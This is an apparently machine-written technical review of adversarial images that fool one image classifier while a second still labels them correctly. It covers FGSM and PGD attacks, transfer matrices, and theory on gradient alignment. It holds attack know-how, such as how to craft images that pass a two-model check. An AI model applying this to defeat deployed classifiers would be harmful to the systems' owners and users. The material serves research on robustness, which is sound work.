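# Adversarial images that fool one classifier but not another

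## Two classifiers, one image: the problem and its terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers have known for more than a decade that image-classifying neural networks have this weakness, and that one altered image often fools several networks, though sometimes it fools only one. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) used an attack called DIVA to alter a photograph of a pineapple, then gave it to a network and to a compressed copy of that network, which stores its numbers in 8 bits so that it can run on a phone or camera. Both versions had labelled the unaltered photograph a pineapple, the original with 100.0 percent confidence and the copy with 98.5 percent. After the change, which a person cannot see, the copy labelled the picture a cairn (a heap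 of stones) with 79.2 percent confidence, while the original still labelled it a pineapple with 76.1 percent confidence.

The target model is the network that the image must fool, here the compressed copy. The reference model is the network that must still label the image correctly, here the original. A selective example is an image that fools the target but not the reference. An adversarial example made on one model transfers if it also fools another. Whether it transfers depends on how the two networks respond to the same small change in the pixels.

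### From pixels to a loss

A classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a label. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes it as a map from n numbers to one of k classes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through its layers and produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into k probabilities that add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability. That probability is called the model's confidence, but a label with high confidence can still be wrong.

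The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y:

L(x, y) = −ln p_y(x)

For the pineapple, the original's loss rose from about 0 to 0.27. The copy's loss rose from 0.015 to at least 1.57, since it gave "cairn" a probability of 79.2 percent, leaving at most 20.8 percent for "pineapple". The change pushed both networks in the wrong direction, but it pushed the original much less, so the original kept its label.

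Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative. An attacker runs almost the same computation, but holds the weights fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, written ∇ₓL(x, y), which contains one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Each number is positive if raising that pixel value slightly would raise the loss, and negative if lowering it slightly would.

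### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into an attack that needs only one backward pass, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after division by 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of 8 levels. The largest change to any one value is called the L∞ distance, or maximum norm. Serban and colleagues describe two other common measures, L0, which counts the altered pixels, and L2, which is ordinary Euclidean distance.

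Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why such small shifts matter. If the weights have average size m, then moving each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight changes the score by ε·m·n. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the change is about 47, although each pixel contributes very little. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected effect on the sum is zero. FGSM is exact for a truly linear classifier. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6 percent error, which rose to 99 percent under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

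The loss of a deep network bends, however, and the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only close by. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) therefore describes an attack in many small steps, with a fresh gradient at each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, its name is projected gradient descent (PGD):

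x₀ = x, or a random point within the budget

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. Clipping pulls each value back inside two limits: it may not stray more than ε from the original pixel, and it must remain a legal pixel value, a requirement that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) spells out for 8-bit images. On the 0-to-255 scale, a proposed value v for a pixel that began at x becomes

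Clip(v) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, v))

With a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can end between 242 and 255. FGSM is the special case of one step with α equal to ε.

Step size and step count determine how much room the attacker has to correct course. Hao and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step of 1 and up to 20 steps, so a pixel could reach its limit and still turn back. In a recent review, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, followed what they call common practice: a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to exactly the budget. Their comparison shows what iteration buys on the attacked network itself. On a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, FGSM succeeded on 49.2 percent of images and the iterated version on 99.6 percent. (On other networks the iterated version often did worse than the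 single step.)

Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD fails to find much stronger attacks. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find anything much better, which explains why PGD became the standard attack for testing classifiers. They also used PGD during training, so that the network learned from the worst images the attack could find. This is called adversarial training, and a network trained this way is called a robust model.

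Attack programs work with fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers, so saving an adversarial image rounds its pixels and can undo the attack. Wang and colleagues found several studies that measured success on the unrounded version, and recommend saving the image in a standard format before testing it. Rounding matters even more when an image must be on the correct side of two decision boundaries.

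### Four outcomes and a gate

Two models and one altered image allow four outcomes.

| | Reference model correct | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model correct** | Both right: the attack failed | Only the reference wrong: the reverse of what the attacker wants |
| **Target model wrong** | Only the target wrong: a selective example | Both wrong: the adversarial example fools both models |

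A two-model gate is a check that an image passes only if two models respond in a prescribed, different way. Take an image x with correct label y, and let target(x') and reference(x') stand for the labels that the two models give to the altered image x'. The image passes if

target(x') ≠ y

reference(x') = y

distance(x, x') ≤ ε

The closeness condition keeps y the correct label, since without it the attacker could submit a picture of something else. A gate may measure closeness with something other than the maximum norm. Gates also exist outside research papers. *pwnies_please*, a write-up of a challenge at a 2021 security competition, describes one in which an ordinary network had to misclassify an image of a horse, a robust network had to classify it correctly, and a comparison of image hashes limited how much the image could change.

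In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) define the problem more generally. They assign a label to each of any number of classifiers and look for the smallest perturbation that makes every classifier output its assigned label. In what they call selective fooling, some of the classifiers must output one chosen wrong label while the rest keep the true one. The gate above is the two-classifier case, except that the target may output any wrong label.

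By definition, every image that passes the gate also fools the target, so the smallest passing perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one that fools the target, whatever the other classifier does. A passing image may not exist. There would be none if the two networks computed the same function, and none within the budget if they differed only far from x. Khan and colleagues call the existence of a solution a very strong assumption about how differently two nominally equivalent classifiers process their inputs, though it often held in their tests.

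Most of the attack literature aims at a different cell of the table. The review by Wang and colleagues collects more than a hundred methods for making adversarial examples transfer, and scores them by how often an unseen model gets the image wrong. For those methods "both wrong" is the ideal result. At the gate it is a failure. If both models start out correct, the arithmetic is

pass rate = (share of images that fool the target) × (1 − share of those that also fool the reference)

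Suppose an attack fools the target every time but also fools the reference in 90 percent of cases. It then fools the target alone on 10 percent of images. A weaker attack that fools the target on 60 percent of images, and the reference on a fifth of those, fools the target alone on 48 percent. Hao and colleagues measured the same effect when they ran plain PGD against compressed copies of three networks. The attack fooled the copies on 98.4 to 98.7 percent of images, but it fooled the copy while leaving the original correct on only 30.2 to 50.9 percent. On roughly half to two thirds of the images, it fooled both.

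### What the attacker can reach

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, and black-box otherwise. With two models, the attacker may have white-box access to both, one, or neither, which gives three main cases.

An attacker who has both models can compute both input gradients and search directly for a change to the image that raises the target's loss while keeping the reference's loss low.

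Often the attacker has access only to the target. Hao and colleagues argue that this is the natural situation for compressed models, since anyone can buy a phone that runs the compressed copy, while the original stays on a company's server. The attacker can then run an ordinary attack on the target and hope that the resulting image does not transfer to the reference. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model to stand in for the reference, then optimise the image using both the target and the surrogate.

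The hardest case is when the attacker has access to neither model. The attacker then needs a surrogate for each, and the image must transfer from the first surrogate to the real target without also transferring to the real reference. Increasing transferability in general is not enough, because it makes the image more likely to fool the reference as well as the target.

Papers define "black-box" differently. Wang and colleagues apply the term both to attackers who rely only on surrogate models and to those who can query the target, whether they see its output scores or only its final label. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses it more strictly, for an attacker who has no access to the target's parameters, gradients or predictions while making the image. An attacker who can repeatedly submit images to a gate and see the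 outcomes has more access than this stricter definition allows, even if the gate's owner never publishes the model's weights.

### Which images count

Researchers differ over which images to include in the denominator of an attack success rate. The compressed ResNet50 of Hao and colleagues labelled 70.1 percent of ordinary test images correctly, so counting every wrong label on the full set as a success would give an attacker a 29.9 percent success rate before any pixels were changed. Mamede and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, which excludes errors that were already there.

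Comparisons between models usually use a stricter filter. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) use the term "transfer" only when both models classified the original image correctly. They tested seven networks and kept the 19,025 images that all seven got right, about 38 percent of the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Hao and colleagues likewise chose sets of 3,000 images that all the relevant models had classified correctly, and *DP-TRAE* (2025) uses 1,000 images that the target models label correctly. By contrast, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) runs each attack on the entire test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

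Ozbulak and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 from their filtered set of 19,025 images and found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5 percent between samples, even with the same attacks and networks. About half of the images changed their label on at least one network after only random noise or a shift in contrast, within a fairly large perturbation budget of 38/255. A gap of a few points between two attacks can therefore come from the choice of images.

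For selective examples, the filter also removes every image on which the two models disagreed from the start. These include images that the target already got wrong and the reference got right, which meet both label conditions of the gate without any attack. Counting them overstates what a study's attack achieved, although leaving them out understates how often an attacker who can choose the photograph would succeed.

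## Experiments that measure transfer between models

To measure transfer, researchers attack each trained classifier in a set separately and show the resulting images to all the others. They record the results in a matrix with one row for each source model, which the attack used to make the images, and one column for each receiving model, which most papers call the "target". The diagonal cells show how well each attack worked on its own source, and the other cells show transfer. At a two-model gate, the receiving model corresponds to the reference model, which the attacker must avoid fooling, so strong transfer usually works against the attacker.

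Some papers tabulate the share of adversarial images that the receiving model gets wrong, while others tabulate the share it still gets right. Papers also use different attacks and perturbation budgets.

### The first matrices

Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that an adversarial example made on one network can fool another. According to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), Szegedy's group tested different networks trained on the same data, and networks trained on subsets with no images in common. These experiments all used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

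Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, went beyond neural networks and measured transfer between every pair of the learning methods they studied. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), reports that every method was vulnerable to examples made on another model of the same kind, and that examples transferred more readily among linear models, support vector machines, decision trees and ensembles than from those methods to deep neural networks. Papernot and colleagues also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

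Liu and colleagues tested transfer on ImageNet, using five convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small filters across it, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They attacked the photographs by running an optimiser for 100 steps on each network. Each cell gives the percentage of attacked images that the receiving model still classified correctly.

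| Source model | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-152** | 0 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 11 |
| **ResNet-101** | 19 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| **ResNet-50** | 23 | 20 | 0 | 21 | 18 |
| **VGG-16** | 22 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| **GoogLeNet** | 39 | 38 | 34 | 19 | 0 |

Away from the diagonal, the receiving model stayed correct on about 20 percent of images on average. A shared design made little difference: VGG-16 images fooled the three ResNets about as often as the ResNets' images fooled each other. Direction mattered more. ResNet-152 withstood 39 percent of the images made on GoogLeNet, while GoogLeNet withstood only 11 percent of those made on ResNet-152. (With 100 images, a gap of two or three points means little.)

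The changes to these images were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 levels out of 255. A budget of 16/255 allows at most 16. When Liu and colleagues kept this size below 2, the images still fooled their source model but did not transfer well.

Those attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that a second network almost never gave targeted images the chosen label. A large share of the images transferred with that label only when they were made by attacking several networks at once.

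Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, extended the matrix to 18 ImageNet networks and 306 ordered pairs. They also found pairs where transfer worked better in one direction. For example, images made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but not the other way round. The two VGG networks were the best sources under every attack. Images made on most of the newer networks tended to transfer only within the same family, which Su and colleagues attributed to features peculiar to each design.

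### Stronger attacks can transfer less

An attack that nearly always fools its source model may transfer worse than a simpler one. In an early example, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compares several attacks on two copies of the network Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. An iterated attack fooled its source in more than 99 percent of cases, and the single-step FGSM fooled it least often, but the transfer rates suggested that attacks that fooled their source more often tended to transfer less often.

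The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern under uniform conditions, with one source model (ResNet-50), 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The cells in this table give the percentage of images each model got wrong. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
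|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FGSM (one step)** | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| **Iterated FGSM** | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| **Iterated FGSM with momentum** | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| **RAP** | 99.9 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23.8 |
| **GRA** | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

Iterating the attack greatly increased its success on ResNet-50 but reduced it on every other network in the table. Adding momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward into each step, raised success on those networks above that of the single-step attack. RAP looks for a region where the loss stays high even if the image shifts slightly, and GRA refines the gradient in another way. With the source model, images and perturbation budget fixed, VGG-16's error rate ranged from 36.5 to 87.8 percent depending on the attack.

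Comparing a new attack with a weak baseline can make it look impressive. Wang and colleagues found that some new methods did not beat established ones when both ran under the same settings. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3 percent across all the benchmark's models, compared with 38.3 percent for plain momentum.

The benchmark can also overstate transfer because it counts every wrong label, including those the model would have given without an attack. One adversarially trained model got 40.0 percent of images wrong under FGSM, 39.7 percent under the iterated version and 40.6 percent with momentum. Since the error rate hardly changed with the attack, the model would probably have got most of those images wrong anyway, as robust models misclassify many ordinary photographs.

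Attacks that search for the smallest change that will fool the source model transfer worst. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) tested two such attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, on CIFAR-10 networks. The images hardly ever fooled a second model, and did not fool even an earlier version of the source model, saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data. An image that only just crosses one network's boundary need not cross another's. Liu and colleagues instead kept enlarging single-step perturbations made on VGG-16 until every image also fooled ResNet-152, which took a root-mean-square change of up to about 81 levels.

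### Robust models as sources

Most early work on transfer tried to improve the attack, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, changed the source model. They used versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained to different degrees of robustness. With each version, they altered 1,000 photographs to be classified under randomly chosen wrong labels, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table cells show how often the receiving model gave the chosen label, using the loss function that worked best of the three they compared on a standard source model. The robustness figure is the L2 size of the perturbations used in training. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

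| Source (ResNet-50) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 77.9 | 40.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| **Robustness 0.1** | 84.0 | 78.8 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| **Robustness 1** | 67.0 | 62.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Even images made on the standard source transferred their chosen labels to other CNNs far more often than Liu and colleagues had seen, so their finding that this almost never happens no longer holds. A slightly robust source did better on all four networks. Increasing its robustness further improved transfer to the two transformers but reduced transfer to the CNNs. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile cues that standard CNNs rely on, so an attack on it doesn't change those cues. When the receiving models were also strongly robust, images made on a standard source did not transfer, but success rose substantially with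 the robustness of the source.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar pattern for untargeted attacks on a wider range of networks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures. For the transfer test they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as receiving models, each in a standard and a robust version. Their attack, called MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over a series of copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. They ran it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. Averaging their full results by type of pair gives the accuracy, in percent, that the receiving models had left:

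| Source → receiving model | CNN → CNN | CNN → transformer | Transformer → CNN | Transformer → transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust → robust** | 9.0 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 6.9 |
| **Robust → standard** | 22.2 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 39.5 |
| **Standard → standard** | 27.3 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 33.9 |
| **Standard → robust** | 46.7 | 54.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 |

The paper's most striking number, a target accuracy of 9.02 percent, is in the first cell and covers only the 21 pairs in which robust CNNs were attacked with images made on other robust CNNs. The average over all robust-to-robust pairs is 13.16 percent. Each cell in the last column comes from a single pair, and the top one is uncertain because the paper's text gives 11.95 percent while its full table gives 6.90 percent.

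Awad and colleagues trained these "robust" models against perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the 16/255 allowed in the transfer test. Ordinary PGD with full access and a budget of 5/255 already cut the accuracy of the seven receiving CNNs to between 6 and 13 percent. The 9.02 percent therefore shows that a transferred attack at 16/255 does about as much damage as a direct one at 5/255, but not that transferred attacks defeat strongly defended models.

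Before the attack, the standard receiving models classified 78.3 percent of images correctly on average, and the robust ones 64.3 percent. Adversarial images made on standard source models reduced the robust models' accuracy to 48.1 percent, about three quarters of its original level. Images made on robust source models reduced it to a fifth of that level. Awad and colleagues attribute the larger drop to features that robust models share.

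Images made on a standard model can still fool a closely related model more often than images made on a robust one. Images made on the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4 percent, while images made on the robust version of EfficientNet-B0 reduced it to 22.9 percent. The same was true of DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201.

### Separating architecture from training data

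Networks that differ in architecture often differ in their training as well, so researchers cannot tell from an ordinary matrix which difference blocks transfer. To separate the two, Mamede and colleagues built 60 deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as real or manipulated. The detectors cover every combination of six backbones (the main body of the network), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training data. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four. For each detector, the researchers altered 2,000 manipulated images within a budget of 8/255 to try to make it classify them as real, then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors.

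They then compared matched pairs of models. To isolate the effect of the backbone, for instance, they kept the pretraining and training data of the source and receiving models fixed, and compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. They ran two attacks, AutoAttack and CW–EOT. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of several methods. CW–EOT optimises one image to work under small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, and aims to push it past the decision boundary by a safety margin. The table gives the increase in transfer success, in percentage points, when both models share a property.

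| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact backbone** | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| **Pretraining** | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| **Training data** | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| **Broad family (CNN or transformer)** | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. The largest effect depends on the attack, so neither architecture nor data is the main driver of transfer in every case. The broad family matters least or nearly least in both columns, so a defender who replaces a CNN with a transformer but keeps the same pretraining has changed less than it seems. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much transfer varies between training runs of the same detector.

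Average transfer was low. An image made on one detector fooled another 7.21 percent of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52 percent with CW–EOT, although both attacks fooled their own source almost every time. The paper's much higher figure of 64.48 percent comes from what it calls a strict oracle, which works as follows:

1. For each receiving detector, exclude every source that has the same backbone or whose training data contain all of the receiving detector's manipulated images.
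2. For each image, collect the attacked versions from all remaining sources, under both attacks.
3. Count a success if at least one of these versions fools the receiving detector.

A detector trained on one kind of manipulation has 30 remaining sources, giving 60 attempts per image. A detector trained on all kinds has 40 sources and 80 attempts. The figure of 64.48 percent is the average over all 60 detectors. It is an upper bound for this set of sources because the oracle is given the information about which attempt worked, while a real attacker would have to submit the versions and see the answers. The exclusions are also less strict than the name suggests, because sources with the same pretraining stay in. Shared pretraining had the largest effect on CW–EOT, which reached 62.59 percent without AutoAttack. Allowing every other detector as a source raises the average from 64.48 to 96.37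 percent.

Attacks from a few source models can transfer well even when the average transfer rate is low, and attacks from different source models fool a detector on different images. For a related reason, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that developers test a model with at least one similar and one dissimilar surrogate.

### Classifiers on hand-designed features

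A reference model could differ more radically from the target by not learning its features from pixels. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a method that predates deep learning. HOG divides a picture into small cells and measures how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell. This discards a lot of fine detail, perhaps including the adversarial perturbation.

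Hsain and colleagues used a VGG16 network to generate adversarial CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on four classical classifiers that use hand-designed HOG features. They tested seven HOG configurations at a budget of 4/255 and an eighth at 8/255. At the smaller budget, FGSM cut the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6 to 59.1 percent of its original value. AlexNet, an older CNN, lost 14.4 percent on the same kind of images. The researchers conclude that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection.

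Their numbers support this less firmly than it sounds, because they measured accuracy on the same images that they had used to train the classifiers. They also report cross-validated accuracy, which estimates performance on unseen images, for one configuration. Side by side, in percent:

| Classifier | Clean, unseen | Clean, training images | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest neighbours** | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
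| **Decision tree** | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 14.9 |
| **Linear support vector machine** | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 17.7 |
| **Kernel support vector machine** | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 13.2 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the accuracy of three of the four classifiers fell roughly to their accuracy on ordinary unseen images. Much of this drop may come from losing memorised answers, which random noise of the same size might also have caused, but the study did not test random noise. The fourth classifier, a linear support vector machine, fell well below its accuracy on unseen images. At 8/255, all four fell well below that level and ended not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Perturbations made on a neural network therefore transfer to these classifiers, though the evidence at 4/255 is mixed.

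FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and configuration. AlexNet's accuracy also fell more under FGSM, by about 13 points compared with 7 under PGD. PGD was far stronger on VGG16 itself, reducing its accuracy to about 1 percent, compared with 18 percent under FGSM. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details specific to VGG16 and that HOG discards those details.

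### The same mistake or a different one

Two models fooled by the same image may give it different wrong labels. Waseda and colleagues used several datasets and sorted the images that fooled both models by whether the wrong labels matched. The models tended to make the same mistake, but they made different mistakes on a substantial share of the images.

A collection of aircraft photographs with 100 classes makes the pattern easier to see, since two models choosing wrong labels at random would agree only about 1 percent of the time. Untargeted attacks often caused both models to make the same mistake. When the wrong labels differed, they were often for aircraft from the same manufacturer. For example, the two models might mistake an aircraft for two different Boeings. Targeted attacks caused the same mistake less often. Among images made on ResNet-18 that also fooled VGG-16, the two networks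 gave the same wrong label in 6.0 to 9.8 percent of cases, depending on the attack.

An image that fools two models may get the same wrong label from both or a different wrong label from each. This difference matters for a defence that raises an alarm whenever the models disagree, because it would catch the image only if the labels differ. It does not matter for a two-model gate, which rejects an image if the reference model makes any error.

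### Reading a matrix for a two-model gate

A transfer matrix shows indirectly how often an ordinary attack produces a selective example by accident. The attacker makes the image on the target model, so the target is the source and the reference is the receiving model. The share of images that the receiving model still classifies correctly is only an upper limit on the pass rate, because it includes images that fooled neither model.

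Let s be the share of attacked images that the source gets wrong, and r the share that the receiving model gets wrong. Then the share of selective examples lies within these limits:

max(0, s − r) ≤ selective share ≤ min(s, 1 − r)

If the attack always fools its source, s is 1 and both limits equal 1 − r. This is the case in the matrix of Liu and colleagues, where every diagonal cell is 0 and every model classified all the original images correctly. The other cells, from 5 to 39 percent, are therefore exact rates of accidental selective examples. Liu and colleagues also ran a single-step attack on ResNet-152. ResNet-152 still classified 4 percent of the resulting images correctly and VGG-16 classified 20 percent correctly, so between 16 and 20 percent of the images were selective.

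In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, VGG-16 stayed correct on 45.4 percent of the FGSM images made on ResNet-50. But FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2 percent, so the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 but not VGG-16 could be anything from 0 to 45.4 percent. For the iterated attack, this share must lie between 63.1 and 63.5 percent, or between 92.1 and 92.5 percent with ViT in place of VGG-16. (These figures may include images that ResNet-50 got wrong before the attack.) An attacker who wants to fool only one of the two models should therefore prefer the iterated attack, although it transfers least of the attacks in the table.

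Some transfer matrices give only an upper limit on the share of images that fool the source but not the other model. Su and colleagues count all images in their transfer rates, including those that failed to fool the source, so the images that did not transfer include both selective examples and failed attacks. Awad and colleagues did not report how often their sources misclassified their own adversarial images at 16/255. Their averages still show that it matters which model is the target and which is the reference. At most 48.1 percent of images could fool a standard target but not a robust reference, compared with at most 26.6 percent when the roles were reversed.

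The deepfake detectors are among the more favourable cases for an attacker. If the averages of Mamede and colleagues also hold for images that both detectors originally classified correctly, AutoAttack fools a typical source detector and leaves a typical second detector correct on about 93 percent of images, and CW–EOT does so on about 80 percent. All these limits apply to one attacked version of each image. An attacker who can submit several versions, made with different attacks or budgets, needs only one to work, and so can succeed on more images than the limit from any single cell of the matrix.

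## Theory: why two models share some weaknesses and not others

The same attack can fool a second network on most images or on very few, depending on the pair of models. A useful explanation has to cover both outcomes, because an attacker facing a two-model gate needs weaknesses that the models do not share. Linear classifiers are a good place to start because there is an exact formula for the smallest change to an image that fools one classifier but not the other.

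### Two linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, from the pixels x. Suppose a positive score means the correct label. If the weight vector w has length 1, the score equals the margin, which is the Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary where the label changes. Let m_T be the target's margin, m_R the reference's margin, and θ the angle between their weight vectors w_T and w_R, so that w_T·w_R = cosθ.

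Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the two scores by w_T·δ and w_R·δ. To pass the gate, δ must satisfy

w_T·δ ≤ −m_T

w_R·δ ≥ −m_R

(Strictly, the image must end just past the target's boundary and just inside the reference's, which adds a negligible amount to the lengths below.)

If the attacker ignores the reference, the shortest perturbation is −m_T·w_T, which has length m_T. It lowers the reference's score by m_T·cosθ. If m_R is larger than m_T·cosθ, the reference still gives the correct label, and the gate doesn't force the attacker to use a longer perturbation.

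Otherwise the attacker must add a sideways step that restores the reference's score without restoring the target's. Let u be the unit vector at right angles to w_T for which w_R = cosθ·w_T + sinθ·u. A step of length t along u leaves the target's score unchanged and raises the reference's score by t·sinθ. The reference's score has to rise by m_T·cosθ − m_R, so

t = (m_T·cosθ − m_R) / sinθ

The two steps are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the total length is

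√(m_T² + t²) = √( (m_T² + m_R² − 2·m_T·m_R·cosθ) / sin²θ )

If m_T = 1, m_R = 0.5 and cosθ = 0.8, the direct attack lowers the reference's score by 0.8, which is 0.3 too much. Each unit of sideways movement restores 0.6, so t is 0.5 and the total length is 1.118, about 12 percent more than the direct attack. With cosθ = 0.99, the reference's score falls 0.49 too far, but each unit of sideways movement restores only 0.14, so the total length rises to about 3.61. The table gives the shortest passing perturbation for more cases, all with m_T = 1.

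| cosθ | m_R = 0.5 | m_R = 0.9 | m_R = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.8** | 1.12 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.9** | 1.36 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.99** | 3.61 | 1.19 | 1 |
| **0.999** | 11.21 | 2.43 | 1 |

It is therefore easy to fool the target model without fooling the reference model, unless both respond to nearly the same directions and the reference has the smaller margin, meaning that the image lies closer to its decision boundary.

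Most attacks, however, continue past the boundary. An attacker who keeps moving along −w_T fools the target after a distance m_T and the reference after a distance m_R/cosθ. With both margins equal to 1, the image is a selective example at distances between 1 and 1.25 if cosθ is 0.8, but only between 1 and 1.01 if cosθ is 0.99. This is one reason plain PGD, which continues past the boundary, so often fooled both the compressed and the original networks of Hao and colleagues. It also fits Waseda and colleagues' finding that attacks searching for the smallest sufficient change hardly ever transfer.

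A deep network's boundary curves, so the angle and margins describe only the neighbourhood of one image, and a sideways step three times as long as the margin may well leave that neighbourhood. With 1,000 classes, the attacker can choose whichever of the target's 999 wrong labels has the direction that overlaps least with the reference's, but the image must also avoid all 999 of the reference's wrong labels. If the perturbation is capped per pixel instead of by Euclidean length, the angle alone no longer determines how large it must be. Two linear classifiers always allow a selective example unless their weight vectors are parallel, but two deep networks may not have one within the perturbation limit.

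### Gradient alignment

Close to a given image, a deep network's input gradient does the job of the weight vector. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to calculate how much an attack on one model raises the loss of another. Suppose the attacker takes a step of Euclidean length ε along the target's gradient. To a first approximation, the reference's loss rises by

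ε · ‖∇ℓ_R‖ · cosθ

Here ‖∇ℓ_R‖ is the length of the reference's input gradient, and θ is now the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the reference would raise its loss by ε·‖∇ℓ_R‖, so cosθ is the share of that increase that carries over. Demontis and colleagues call this quantity gradient alignment.

A third factor, besides alignment and gradient size, is how much the loss of the model used to craft the attack varies when that model is retrained on a different sample of the same data. If it varies a lot, the attack may find a peak in the loss that exists only in that one trained model. The loss varies more for complex models, which can fit their training data very closely, than for models trained with a penalty on large weights.

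To test the three factors, Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, each in a simple and a complex version. They trained the attacked models and the receiving models on separate sets of 5,900 digits. For each kind they could attack through gradients, the simple version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool directly. Attacks made on simple models also transferred better, even when those models had learned from only a fifth of the data. Alignment between two models, measured on the unmodified digits, correlated with how similar the perturbations made on them were and with how much damage a transferred attack did relative to a direct one.

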